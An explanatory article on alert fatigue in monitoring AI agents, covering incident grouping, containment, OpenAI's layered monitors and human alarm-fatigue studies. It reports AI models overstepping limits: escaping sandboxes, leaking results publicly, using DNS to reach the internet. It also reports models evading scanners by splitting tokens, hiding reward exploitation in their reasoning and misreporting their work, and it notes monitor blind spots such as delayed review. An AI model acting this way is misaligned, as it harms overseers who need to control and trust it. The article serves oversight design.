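# Alert fatigue in AI monitoring: grouping alerts into incidents and separating automatic containment from human alerting

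## From a monitored event to a human decision

Alert fatigue is a decline in how quickly or how well people respond when they receive many alerts, especially false or repeated ones. It occurs in hospitals, industrial control rooms and security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and handle the alerts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, attribute it to a mismatch between detection rules designed to miss as little as possible and the limited number of analysts who read the results.

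Companies that run AI agents now face the same mismatch. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, for minutes or days with little supervision. Nobody can read along with all of them, so the companies use a monitor, which is a program, often itself an AI model, that examines an agent's actions or reasoning and flags what looks wrong. Someone must then decide what to do about the flags.

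### One blocked connection, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a software company asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the only thing it may reach on the network is the company's own package repository. The test needs a library that the repository lacks. At 14:02 the agent tries to download the library from a public address, and the firewall blocks the connection.

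The line that the firewall writes in its log is an **event**, meaning one recorded observation, such as a tool call, a network request or a monitor's flag. Most events are insignificant. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioners' reports of large companies whose logging systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. One refused connection from an agent trying to get a library is a very ordinary event.

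At 14:03 the agent tries again through a different server, and now a rule fires. An **alert** is an event, or a rule's verdict on events, that the system puts forward for a decision. A rule that fires only when a refusal is followed by a new route comes closer to catching an attempt to get round the firewall than one that fires on every refusal, which turns every mistyped address into an alert. Chetan Arora, who works on software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, asks for the narrower kind of rule in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*. An OpenAI agent collecting public figures on medical spending was refused access by the Australian Medicare website and tried another way in. Arora thinks "was denied access, then tried a different way again" should have counted as a red flag.

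By 14:05 the firewall has logged four refusals, the rule has raised two alerts, and an AI monitor has raised a third about a sentence in the agent's reasoning on avoiding the firewall. All three alerts concern the same behaviour. An **incident** is a set of related alerts handled as one case, with one owner and one history. Here the run identifier links the alerts, and anyone who opens the case also sees the four log lines.

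The system must then notify someone of the event, either immediately or later. A **page** is an alert that interrupts a person on duty and requires an immediate response. The alternative is to put the alert in a queue that someone reads in the morning. Paging uses up attention, and people respond less reliably as interruptions become more frequent, so designers have good reason to limit pages.

If the system sends a page, the responder, who examines alerts and decides what to do, has to work out what caused the incident. The agent may have been trying to get the library and mistaken the firewall for a fault. The package store may be down, with every agent in the company about to do the same thing. Or the agent may have understood the restriction and deliberately tried to bypass it. The log lines alone fit all three explanations, so the responder also needs the agent's instructions, its reasoning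 and a record of what, if anything, left the sandbox.

**Containment** is an action that limits harm, such as pausing a run, cutting network access, revoking a credential or ending a process. Pausing the run causes a short delay. Ending the process may lose the agent's work, and revoking a credential that other agents share will stop them too.

The last step is restoration, the return to normal work. The responder resumes the run, issues new credentials, adds the missing library to the store and records whether the alert was true. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small version of this, using a monitor OpenAI built for a model that works on its own for very long periods. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and lets the model continue if the trigger was false.

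Some harm cannot be undone. In the same post, OpenAI describes telling the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the benchmark contest had already seen the method and later used it.

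These steps can come in a different order. OpenAI's pause on the long-running model takes effect before the user decides anything, an arrangement known as contain first. In the invented case, the agent kept working until the responder stepped in.

### What the monitor watches

An agent's transcript is the richest source of events. It holds the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls (requests to run a program, open a file or fetch a page) with their results, and usually its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before acting. An office SOC has no such record of an intruder's reasoning. The chain of thought can reveal what the model intends. In another case from OpenAI's post on long-horizon models, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a string that serves as a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them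 only when the program ran. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both made clear that it was circumventing the scanner.

Each of those steps could pass as acceptable on its own. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to evaluate the whole trajectory, the full sequence of what an agent reasoned and did in a run, and where that sequence is heading. An alert may therefore rest on forty events, none of them suspicious by itself, rather than on a single event that triggers a rule.

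Much of the transcript is the agent's own account, which weakens it as evidence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their training rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. A model can learn to hide misconduct if training lowers its reward whenever its reasoning reveals it, so OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* adds that, according to the company, advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

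So a monitor also needs records that the agent does not write. Network logs show which addresses a machine contacted. Identity logs show which account or credential signed in to which system, and when. System telemetry covers the processes that ran and the resources they used. In the invented case, the firewall's log would hold the refused connections even if the agent told its user that it had contacted only the package store. These records help only while the agent cannot alter them, and Arora lists an agent editing its own activity logs among the things current monitoring is likely to miss.

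OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, sets out a four-layer monitoring system, and NDTV Profit describes what each layer does. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal computations. The probes take little compute, and OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. Because they may still miss some cases, OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity they clear. In Layer 1, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Anything it flags goes to Layer 2, where an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code in isolation to check the evidence. For sensitive workloads, Layer 3 then compares the transcript with network logs, telemetry and earlier incidents before any person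 is alerted. Internal coding agents and the training runs of the most advanced models skip the probes and start at Layer 1.

A flag can therefore be dropped at several points without a person seeing it, and some true flags don't need a responder. OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and for alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). The security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, such as an agent that has escaped its sandbox. The alignment investigator collects behaviour worth studying, even if it poses no immediate risk. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of the company's ways of measuring a model, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

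### How this differs from watching an office network

Ndichu and colleagues divide alert handling in a SOC into filtering out likely false alerts, ranking the rest, correlating related alerts into incidents, and helping the analyst interpret what remains. Someone who monitors AI agents has to do all four tasks, and the main difference is the population being monitored.

People on an office network have different jobs, habits and machines, and most work at human pace, whereas an AI developer may have thousands of copies of one model working at once, often under the same standing instructions and in identical sandboxes. Those copies can reasonably be expected to fail in the same way when they meet the same obstacle, though this is an inference, not a measured result. In a case consistent with this, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an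 OpenAI agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried a series of ways round it. The agent disguised suspicious content and built up a payload in small steps, so that no single step looked wrong, before settling on an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that the wording of its own developer prompt, the standing instructions its engineers had written for the agent, had encouraged the behaviour. Similar incidents became less frequent after OpenAI changed the wording, though they did not stop, so one prompt had contributed to a group of related alerts.

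Suppose 2,000 copies of an agent are running and one in twenty will set off an alert in a day. If they fail independently, a responder sees 100 alerts spread over 24 hours, or one about every 14 minutes. If they fail because the package store went down at 14:00, the same 100 alerts arrive within minutes. The responder can cope with the first pattern, but not with the second unless something groups the 100 alerts into one incident. Office networks have bursts too, since a faulty software update can set off the same alert on every laptop in a building. The difference is one of degree, but with agents a common cause is the first thing to suspect.

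An agent can also move to its next attempt in seconds, which adds to the problem. Some behaviour can't be seen in any single run. Arora points to coordination between agents, which is visible only across the group, and to slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to trigger an alarm. A monitor that examines each transcript separately, however carefully, will tend to miss the coordination.

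### OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents

The fullest public numbers for a working system come from OpenAI, which in March 2026 described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. These agents are a demanding test for monitoring because, according to IT Brief UK, they can reach select company systems, read the documentation and code of the safeguards around them, and in some cases try to alter those safeguards.

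The monitoring model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session within 30 minutes after it ended. It read the full conversation history, including reasoning and tool outputs, and looked for behaviour at odds with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules. It gave each interaction a category and a severity level. Suspicious cases went to people on the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team. The 30 minutes do not include the time a person took to respond.

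The system covered tens of millions of trajectories in about five months. IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. Shapiro's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (2026) gives the same figures but does not independently confirm them, because she drew on the same post and wrote with the help of an AI model.

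A thousand alerts in five months is six or seven a day, few enough for two teams to read with care. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, fewer than one trajectory in 20,000 produced an alert. The figure is not a count of misbehaviour, because many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI's staff deliberately provoked the agents to test the monitor, and because low-severity behaviour was not sent to staff. Shapiro reports that OpenAI labels three kinds of behaviour "common", including getting round restrictions and misreporting to the user what the agent did, and that the label means less than 1% of traffic. One per cent of 20 million is 200,000. The true number may be far lower, but cases of minor misconduct could still greatly outnumber the thousand that went to people. The number of alerts staff had to read therefore depended heavily on where OpenAI drew the line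 between low and moderate severity.

OpenAI says it cannot yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in open-ended traffic. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, and found others, but that is a modest standard because employees report what they happen to notice. It also scored perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

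Monitoring coverage was also less certain than it first appeared. In March, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, tested the company's monitoring that summer. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the coding traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They also found that the monitor began its review only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could delay its review indefinitely. The test was a pilot and covered a later period than the March figure, so it does not refute that figure, but it does give a reason to have an outsider check any coverage number that comes from the monitor's owner. OpenAI has since widened the system, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that monitoring now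 covers all internal deployments that use tools.

Diario TI reports that by October false alarms were keeping OpenAI from paging people round the clock for most of its workloads, though six or seven alerts a day may seem easy for people to handle. Even a prompt human response leaves an agent time to act. In September a model in a training run used DNS queries, the look-ups that turn website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, which left up to 18 minutes in which the model could act with no person looking. Designers of such systems therefore have to decide what should reach a person and what should happen before a person has looked.

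## Why people respond worse when alerts are many

Writers use "alert fatigue" to mean different things. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) uses it for a shortage of capacity, where analysts receive more alerts than they can investigate. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) uses it for hospital staff who have heard so many false alarms that the sound has become background noise. A reviewer with time to open every alert can still miss a true one because true ones are so rare. Attention also fades over a long watch, even when there are few alerts.

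These four mechanisms would make people respond worse under different conditions, so they need different remedies. In the table, precision means the share of alerts that are true.

| Mechanism | Responses get worse when | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little time per alert | Many alerts reach each person at once, true or false | Fewer alerts, more people, quicker access to the evidence |
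| Learned distrust | This kind of alert has usually been false, even if it is infrequent | Higher precision for that kind of alert |
| Rare true cases | Almost nothing the person examines is harmful, even with ample time | More true cases in the stream, such as injected tests |
| Loss of attention | The person has been watching for a long time, even if little happened | Shorter watches, breaks, or a page in place of continuous watching |

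Suppose a team with one analyst receives 400 alerts a day, of which four are true. Adding a second analyst doubles the time available for each alert but leaves precision, the share of alerts that are true, at 1%. Dropping half the alerts at random does the same but also discards, on average, two of the four true ones. Only removing false alerts improves both time and precision, and removing 200 of them raises precision only to 2%.

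### Too little time

The standard case from industrial control rooms is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated and found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every two and a half seconds. Nobody can assess alarms at that rate, even if they are rested and trust the alarms. The case doesn't prove that fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion, because a control valve was also shut while the control system showed it as open.

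Time pressure is less dramatic in hospitals, but reacting to alarms still takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time, according to the systematic review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) has the best numbers on how response changes with alert volume. It uses the electronic records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for instance to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit.

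Clinicians who saw more patients or held more appointments accepted reminders at about the same rate as the others. Competition between alerts within one visit therefore explains the result better than a general shortage of time does. If the same holds for people who monitor AI agents, they will handle ten alerts that arrive together worse than ten spread over a day. This is an extrapolation from reminders to clinicians, but it suggests that the bursts of alerts identical agents produce are a harder problem than a steady flow.

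But Ancker and colleagues cite an influential systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors override, and a later study with the same result. Their own study is observational. They adjusted for how many illnesses each clinician's patients had, but patients who trigger many reminders may differ in other ways that make a reminder less useful.

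### Distrust learned from false alarms

The cry-wolf effect is psychologists' name for people ceasing to answer an alarm that has often been false. People learn this quickly in laboratory experiments, as Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) note in the introduction to *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. One proposed explanation is probability matching, in which people come to answer an alarm about as often as it turns out to be true. If one alarm in ten is true, they answer about one in ten, and if true and false alarms look alike, about nine in ten true alarms go unanswered.

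Drew and colleagues measured how often hospital alarms are wrong. They recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in five intensive care units at one San Francisco hospital during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled an irregular heart rhythm against the stored heart traces, blood pressures and patient records. They judged 88.8% of these alarms false; brushing one's teeth can be enough to trigger one.

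Even true alarms often required no action from nurses. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% marked episodes too short to need treatment. The study gives evidence that these nurses had good reason to distrust their monitors, but it does not show whether they did, because Drew and colleagues counted alarms and not responses.

In a children's hospital, Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses took longer to answer an alarm when the same patient's monitor had recently produced more nonactionable alarms, meaning alarms that called for no intervention. This is about the most direct hospital evidence for learned distrust, but they called the work exploratory and said in advance that the sample was too small for a model with several variables. Lack of time could also produce the delay, because a nurse who has just answered thirty alarms is behind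 with other work.

Ancker and colleagues found a pattern that fits distrust more closely. A quarter of the reminders were repeats, shown to the same clinician about the same patient within the same year. They used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not review a million alerts by hand. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, and 51.9% when they had accepted it.

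The evidence is weaker for simple habituation, in which people respond less to any alert as it becomes familiar. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and only one showed an early peak in responses and then a drop. It was a flu vaccine reminder, so the season probably explains the pattern. In an earlier trial of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for research, the response rate did decline, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for refreshing the look of alerts every few months is therefore mixed.

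Removing bad alerts helps, though perhaps not by much. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it retired its irrelevant drug alerts and 86% afterward. The remaining alerts may have been nearly as useless as the retired ones, or the pharmacists may have kept distrusting alerts after the system improved. The override rate doesn't show which explanation is right, and each would require a different next step.

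### Rare true cases and long watches

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even when the images are no harder to search. Volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

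This matters for SOCs because true attacks are far rarer than one in a hundred. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts belonged to a true attack. At that rate, an analyst who reads 100 alerts a day would see one from a true attack about every 100 working days. OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents raises only a few alerts a day, which should leave ample time for each, but no real conversation reached the highest severity level, so reviewers get almost no practice at recognising the most serious cases. It is uncertain how far findings from a laboratory search task apply to a person reading an agent's transcript, since the transcript provides much more information than a glance at an image.

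A monitor with low precision makes responders distrust its alerts and also makes real problems rare among them, so distrust and rarity usually occur together. Their effects should still look different in the records. A responder who distrusts an alert opens it late or not at all, while one affected by rarity opens it on time, reads it and wrongly clears it. A team can begin to tell which problem it has by recording when someone opened each alert and what they decided.

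*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) briefly summarizes the long-running research on human watchkeeping, which finds that detection gets worse as the signal becomes rarer and the watch longer. Hospital research offers some support. Bonafide's group later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours, and Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that response depended on how long the nurse had been working, the severity of the condition, the nurse-to-patient ratio, and physical and mental fatigue.

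Tiredness from a long shift is not quite the same as a lapse in attention, so the finding is only partial support. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, is weaker evidence in the other direction. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month reported no more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer, but we can infer little from days worked per month about the seventh hour of a watch.

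The remedy depends on the job. People who continuously watch a live feed of agent activity need someone to relieve them, but shorter shifts would not help with this problem for people who do other work until a page arrives.

### What security teams report

There is less evidence from SOCs than the popularity of the term "alert fatigue" would suggest. For a 2022 paper on false alarms, Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21. Ndichu and colleagues cite that paper as showing that analysts felt their decisions got worse under a steady stream of false alarms. The study did not compare the accuracy of analysts' decisions under light and heavy load.

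Alahmadi and colleagues also distinguished alarms that are wrong from alarms that are technically correct but have a legitimate cause, such as an administrator running an unusual script. Many of the alarms that analysts dismiss are of the second kind, but raw false-alarm rates don't separate the two. The same will happen with AI agents. A rule that fires when an agent reads a credentials file may be right every time, even though the user asked the agent to read it. Better detection won't remove such alerts, because the monitor needs to know what the agent had permission to do.

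Ndichu and colleagues list several ways analysts cope with this kind of load: rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the severity score that a tool assigns. Each saves time but creates a blind spot that a capable attacker could use. They also propose measuring fatigue directly, as the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift, but their evidence that accuracy drops comes from analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports. A 2025 review by Tariq and colleagues covers similar ground but, by their account, is organised around how analysts and software divide the work and treats alert screening only briefly.

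Vendors' numbers are much more widely known. The often-repeated claim that security teams cannot deal with 67% of their daily alerts comes from a 2023 survey of 2,000 analysts by Vectra AI, which sells threat detection software. The survey shows that many analysts feel swamped, but not how many alerts their teams left unread, because respondents estimated the figure. "Cannot deal with" could mean either that nobody opened an alert or that a rule closed it in bulk, and the figure doesn't show whether any of the neglected alerts were true. Vectra also benefits from a high number. A team's own ticket records are a much better source for planning.

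### When ignoring an alert is sensible

Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses on a general children's ward did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms. The nurses had frequently concluded that no further assessment or intervention was necessary, so fatigue may not explain all of the unanswered alarms. The study behind the report, *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), notes that children outside intensive care can generate up to 152 alarms each per day, and that as few as 1% of alarms there are clinically important. Responding to every alarm would leave nurses too little time to care for their patients.

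Checking an alert is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the alert's precision, *H* is the harm a response would prevent if the alert is true, and *c* is the effort of checking. If an alert is true once in a thousand times and takes ten minutes to check, checking it is worthwhile only if catching a true one saves more than 10,000 minutes, or about 170 hours of work. An alert about a script that wastes some computing time doesn't meet that threshold, but one about an agent that might be copying a company's model to an outside server plainly does. The same precision can therefore justify ignoring one alert and paging someone for another.

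A low response rate is therefore poor evidence of fatigue. In discussing their own results, Ancker and colleagues concede that many overrides are appropriate, because the doctor has information about the patient that the software lacks, and that fewer overrides would not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Staff can also neglect alerts without being exhausted by them. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on the record system's alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved".

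Still, the rational account is incomplete. Under the formula, a responder who can't tell alerts of one type apart should check all of them or none. Under probability matching, the responder would instead answer one in ten if one in ten is true, which does worse than the better of those two policies. The formula also works only if precision stays constant. A type of alert that was false all year can be true the next time, and an attacker who knows which alerts a team ignores has a reason to choose an attack that triggers them.

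Researchers can show fatigue only by showing that people mishandle *true* alerts more often as the load grows, and few have done so. Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patient charts in which experts identified drug-interaction warnings that clinicians should not have overridden. The only factor linked to those bad overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. They also cite a trial of public health messages, in which the odds that a recipient remembered a message fell by 41% with each additional message per week. Both findings are hard to explain as sensible neglect, particularly the first, because the experts had already excluded justified overrides.

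Alarm fatigue has also been linked to deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Staff would presumably have remembered some of the alarms if they had considered and dismissed them, which suggests they didn't notice them.

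Most of the hospital literature does not attempt this separation. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, explicitly treats overriding and reduced attention as a single construct. It reports a greater loss of vigilance among nurses who saw more than 20 alerts a shift than among those who saw fewer than ten, based partly on self-reports. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* acknowledges that researchers have not established how strongly alarm load and alarm fatigue are related and do not agree on how to measure fatigue. Alert volume seems likely to do some harm beyond sensible neglect, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how much.

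### People who review AI agents

No published experiment appears to have varied how many flags an AI monitor sends to people and measured how well those people judge the flags. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the question well with two guards for the same coding agent, one that escalates five actions a day to a person and one that escalates five hundred. Its results come from a model of a tiring reviewer, not from tests on people.

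The existing research concerns approval requests, in which an agent stops and asks a person before it acts. These differ from a monitor's flags because most concern routine steps and the person answering usually wants the task finished, whereas a responder's job is to find trouble. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

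Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. The paper also cites a figure of 93% for the share of requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that users approve. This figure has the same weakness as the nurses' 67%, since most requests may well deserve approval. In the survey, though, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

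*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked the behaviour of 400 people across 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. People approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

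Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because they expect a reviewer with well-earned trust to approve more but inspect just as closely. That argument is weak, since people who have good reason to trust a source usually check it less, and saving effort is much of the point of trusting it. To decide between habituation and earned trust, we would need to know whether the agents' code improved, which Yu and colleagues did not measure and list as a limitation.

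Reducing the number of requests does not necessarily improve people's decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 actions by a simulated agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action individually let through about 40% of the seven. People who could set rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but about 60% of the seven got through, nearly all with explicit approval at the time. This result counts against the idea that fewer interruptions alone lead to better judgement, although the two designs differed in more than the number of requests, and 18 requests is a small number.

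Some bad approvals have nothing to do with fatigue. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them malicious. With an ordinary prompt that described only the next step, people approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. With a display that quoted the user's original restriction and linked the request to the earlier steps behind it, they approved 24.2%. Twelve requests are too few to tire people, and malicious ones were not rare, so the ordinary prompt failed because it left out what people needed to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same fault in practice. Among 290 reports of problems with agents, 31 involved an approval request too uninformative to judge, and 80 involved users who had switched to approving everything automatically.

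However, reviewers take longer to decide when they are shown better evidence. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33.2 seconds with the fuller display. A reviewer with five hundred requests a day would spend more than four and a half hours on them instead of a little over two, which brings back the time shortage that fatigue research started from.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants often missed defects that passed the automatic checks, and remained highly confident, but they readily found defects that made a check fail visibly. A monitor's flag can be a similarly visible signal, provided the person has not learned from earlier flags to dismiss it.

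## Estimating the alert load before a monitor goes live

Whether responders learn to dismiss a monitor's flags depends largely on how often the flags are wrong. Before the monitor goes live, a designer can estimate this rate and the hours of review the flags will require.

### How many alerts will be true

Precision depends on three rates. The base rate *q* is the share of all monitored activity that is truly harmful. The detection rate *r* is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Out of *N* runs, *qN* are harmful and the monitor flags *rqN* of them. The other (1 − *q*)*N* are harmless and it flags *f*(1 − *q*)*N* of those. Dividing true alerts by all alerts cancels *N*:

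precision = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day and one of them is harmful. Even a monitor that catches 90% of harmful runs and flags only 0.1% of harmless ones would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day and an average of 0.9 true ones. If each takes ten minutes to review, a day's alerts would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

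| Setting | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision | Review time a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *r* = 90%, *f* = 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1 in 1,100 | 167 hours |
| *f* falls to 0.01% | 100 | 0.9 | 1 in 110 | 17 hours |
| *r* rises to 100% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 167 hours |

Perfect detection would catch one more harmful run every ten days and add one minute of review a day. That may be well worth having, but it would barely change precision. Cutting false positives tenfold would save 150 hours of review a day. For half the alerts to be true, the false positive rate *f* would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million.

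Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that each day writes 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. Axelsson's point is that we should judge a false-positive rate against the number of intrusions we expect to find, even when the rate looks small.

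Axelsson's argument is weaker on how people respond to false alarms. He assumed that a security officer would tolerate them only up to about half of the total, based on research on plant operators, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Low precision can also be acceptable when the harm is grave, though in the invented example finding one harmful run takes about 185 hours of checking.

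The formula also uses an average base rate, but harm from AI agents may be very uneven. If nothing harmful happened for 199 days and then a badly worded prompt made 200 runs harmful in one day, the average would still be one harmful run a day. On the bad day, 180 of about 1,180 alerts would be true, or 15%. Every alert before then would have been false, so after months of dismissing alerts, responders would be used to doing so.

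### Where the rates come from

As long as harm is rare, the number of alerts is close to *N* × *f* and hardly depends on *q*, which nobody knows in advance. A team can measure *f* by running the monitor silently on ordinary traffic before it goes live. If the monitor raises no false alert in *n* harmless runs, *f* could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Showing that *f* is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless runs without a false alert.

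The detection rate is harder to measure, because real misconduct is scarce. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, it blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

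Those rates are per tool call, and a designer who applies them to whole runs will badly underestimate the load. If a harmless run makes 100 calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 33%. Errors within a run probably aren't independent, so the real figure should be lower, but it will still be far above 0.4%. Axelsson faced the same problem and solved it by treating ten log records as one event.

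Error rates also depend on the traffic. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of the same classifier on tasks that varied in how specific and how risky the request was. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones and missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's system lets some actions through without consulting the classifier, and across all 253 actions in the test, the system blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones and missed 81% of the dangerous ones. These numbers are rough, because the account is second-hand and a language model did much of the labelling. Of the classifier's 49 blocks, 27 were correct, a precision of 55%, because more than half of the actions in the test were dangerous. If one action in a million were dangerous, the same error rates would make about one block in a million correct.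 Precision measured on a test set with so many dangerous actions therefore can't be used to plan for traffic where they are rare.

The review time per alert is also a guess. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, assume every alert takes equally long to review, because they know of no model of review time that practitioners have endorsed. In their study, six detection rules at one company produced 15,060 alerts in a week that included a simulated attack. Reviewing them would take 2,510 hours, or about 45 shifts a day, at ten minutes each, but only between four and five shifts a day at one minute each. Timing a few dozen real reviews is a better basis for a staffing plan than the ten minutes assumed here.

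### Why a nearly full queue is slow

A team can have enough hours in the day to read every alert and still read them late. Suppose one responder takes alerts in order of arrival, the alerts arrive at random and independently, and review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Queueing theorists call this the M/M/1 queue, and its mean wait is

mean wait = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

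where *s* is the average review time and *ρ* is the load, the share of the responder's time that reviews take up. With ten-minute reviews, the wait is 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes at 80% load and 10 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 190 minutes at 95%.

| Load | Alerts an hour | Mean wait | Share waiting over 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.0 | 10 minutes | 11% |
| 75% | 4.5 | 30 minutes | 35% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 40 minutes | 44% |
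| 90% | 5.4 | 90 minutes | 67% |
| 95% | 5.7 | 190 minutes | 82% |

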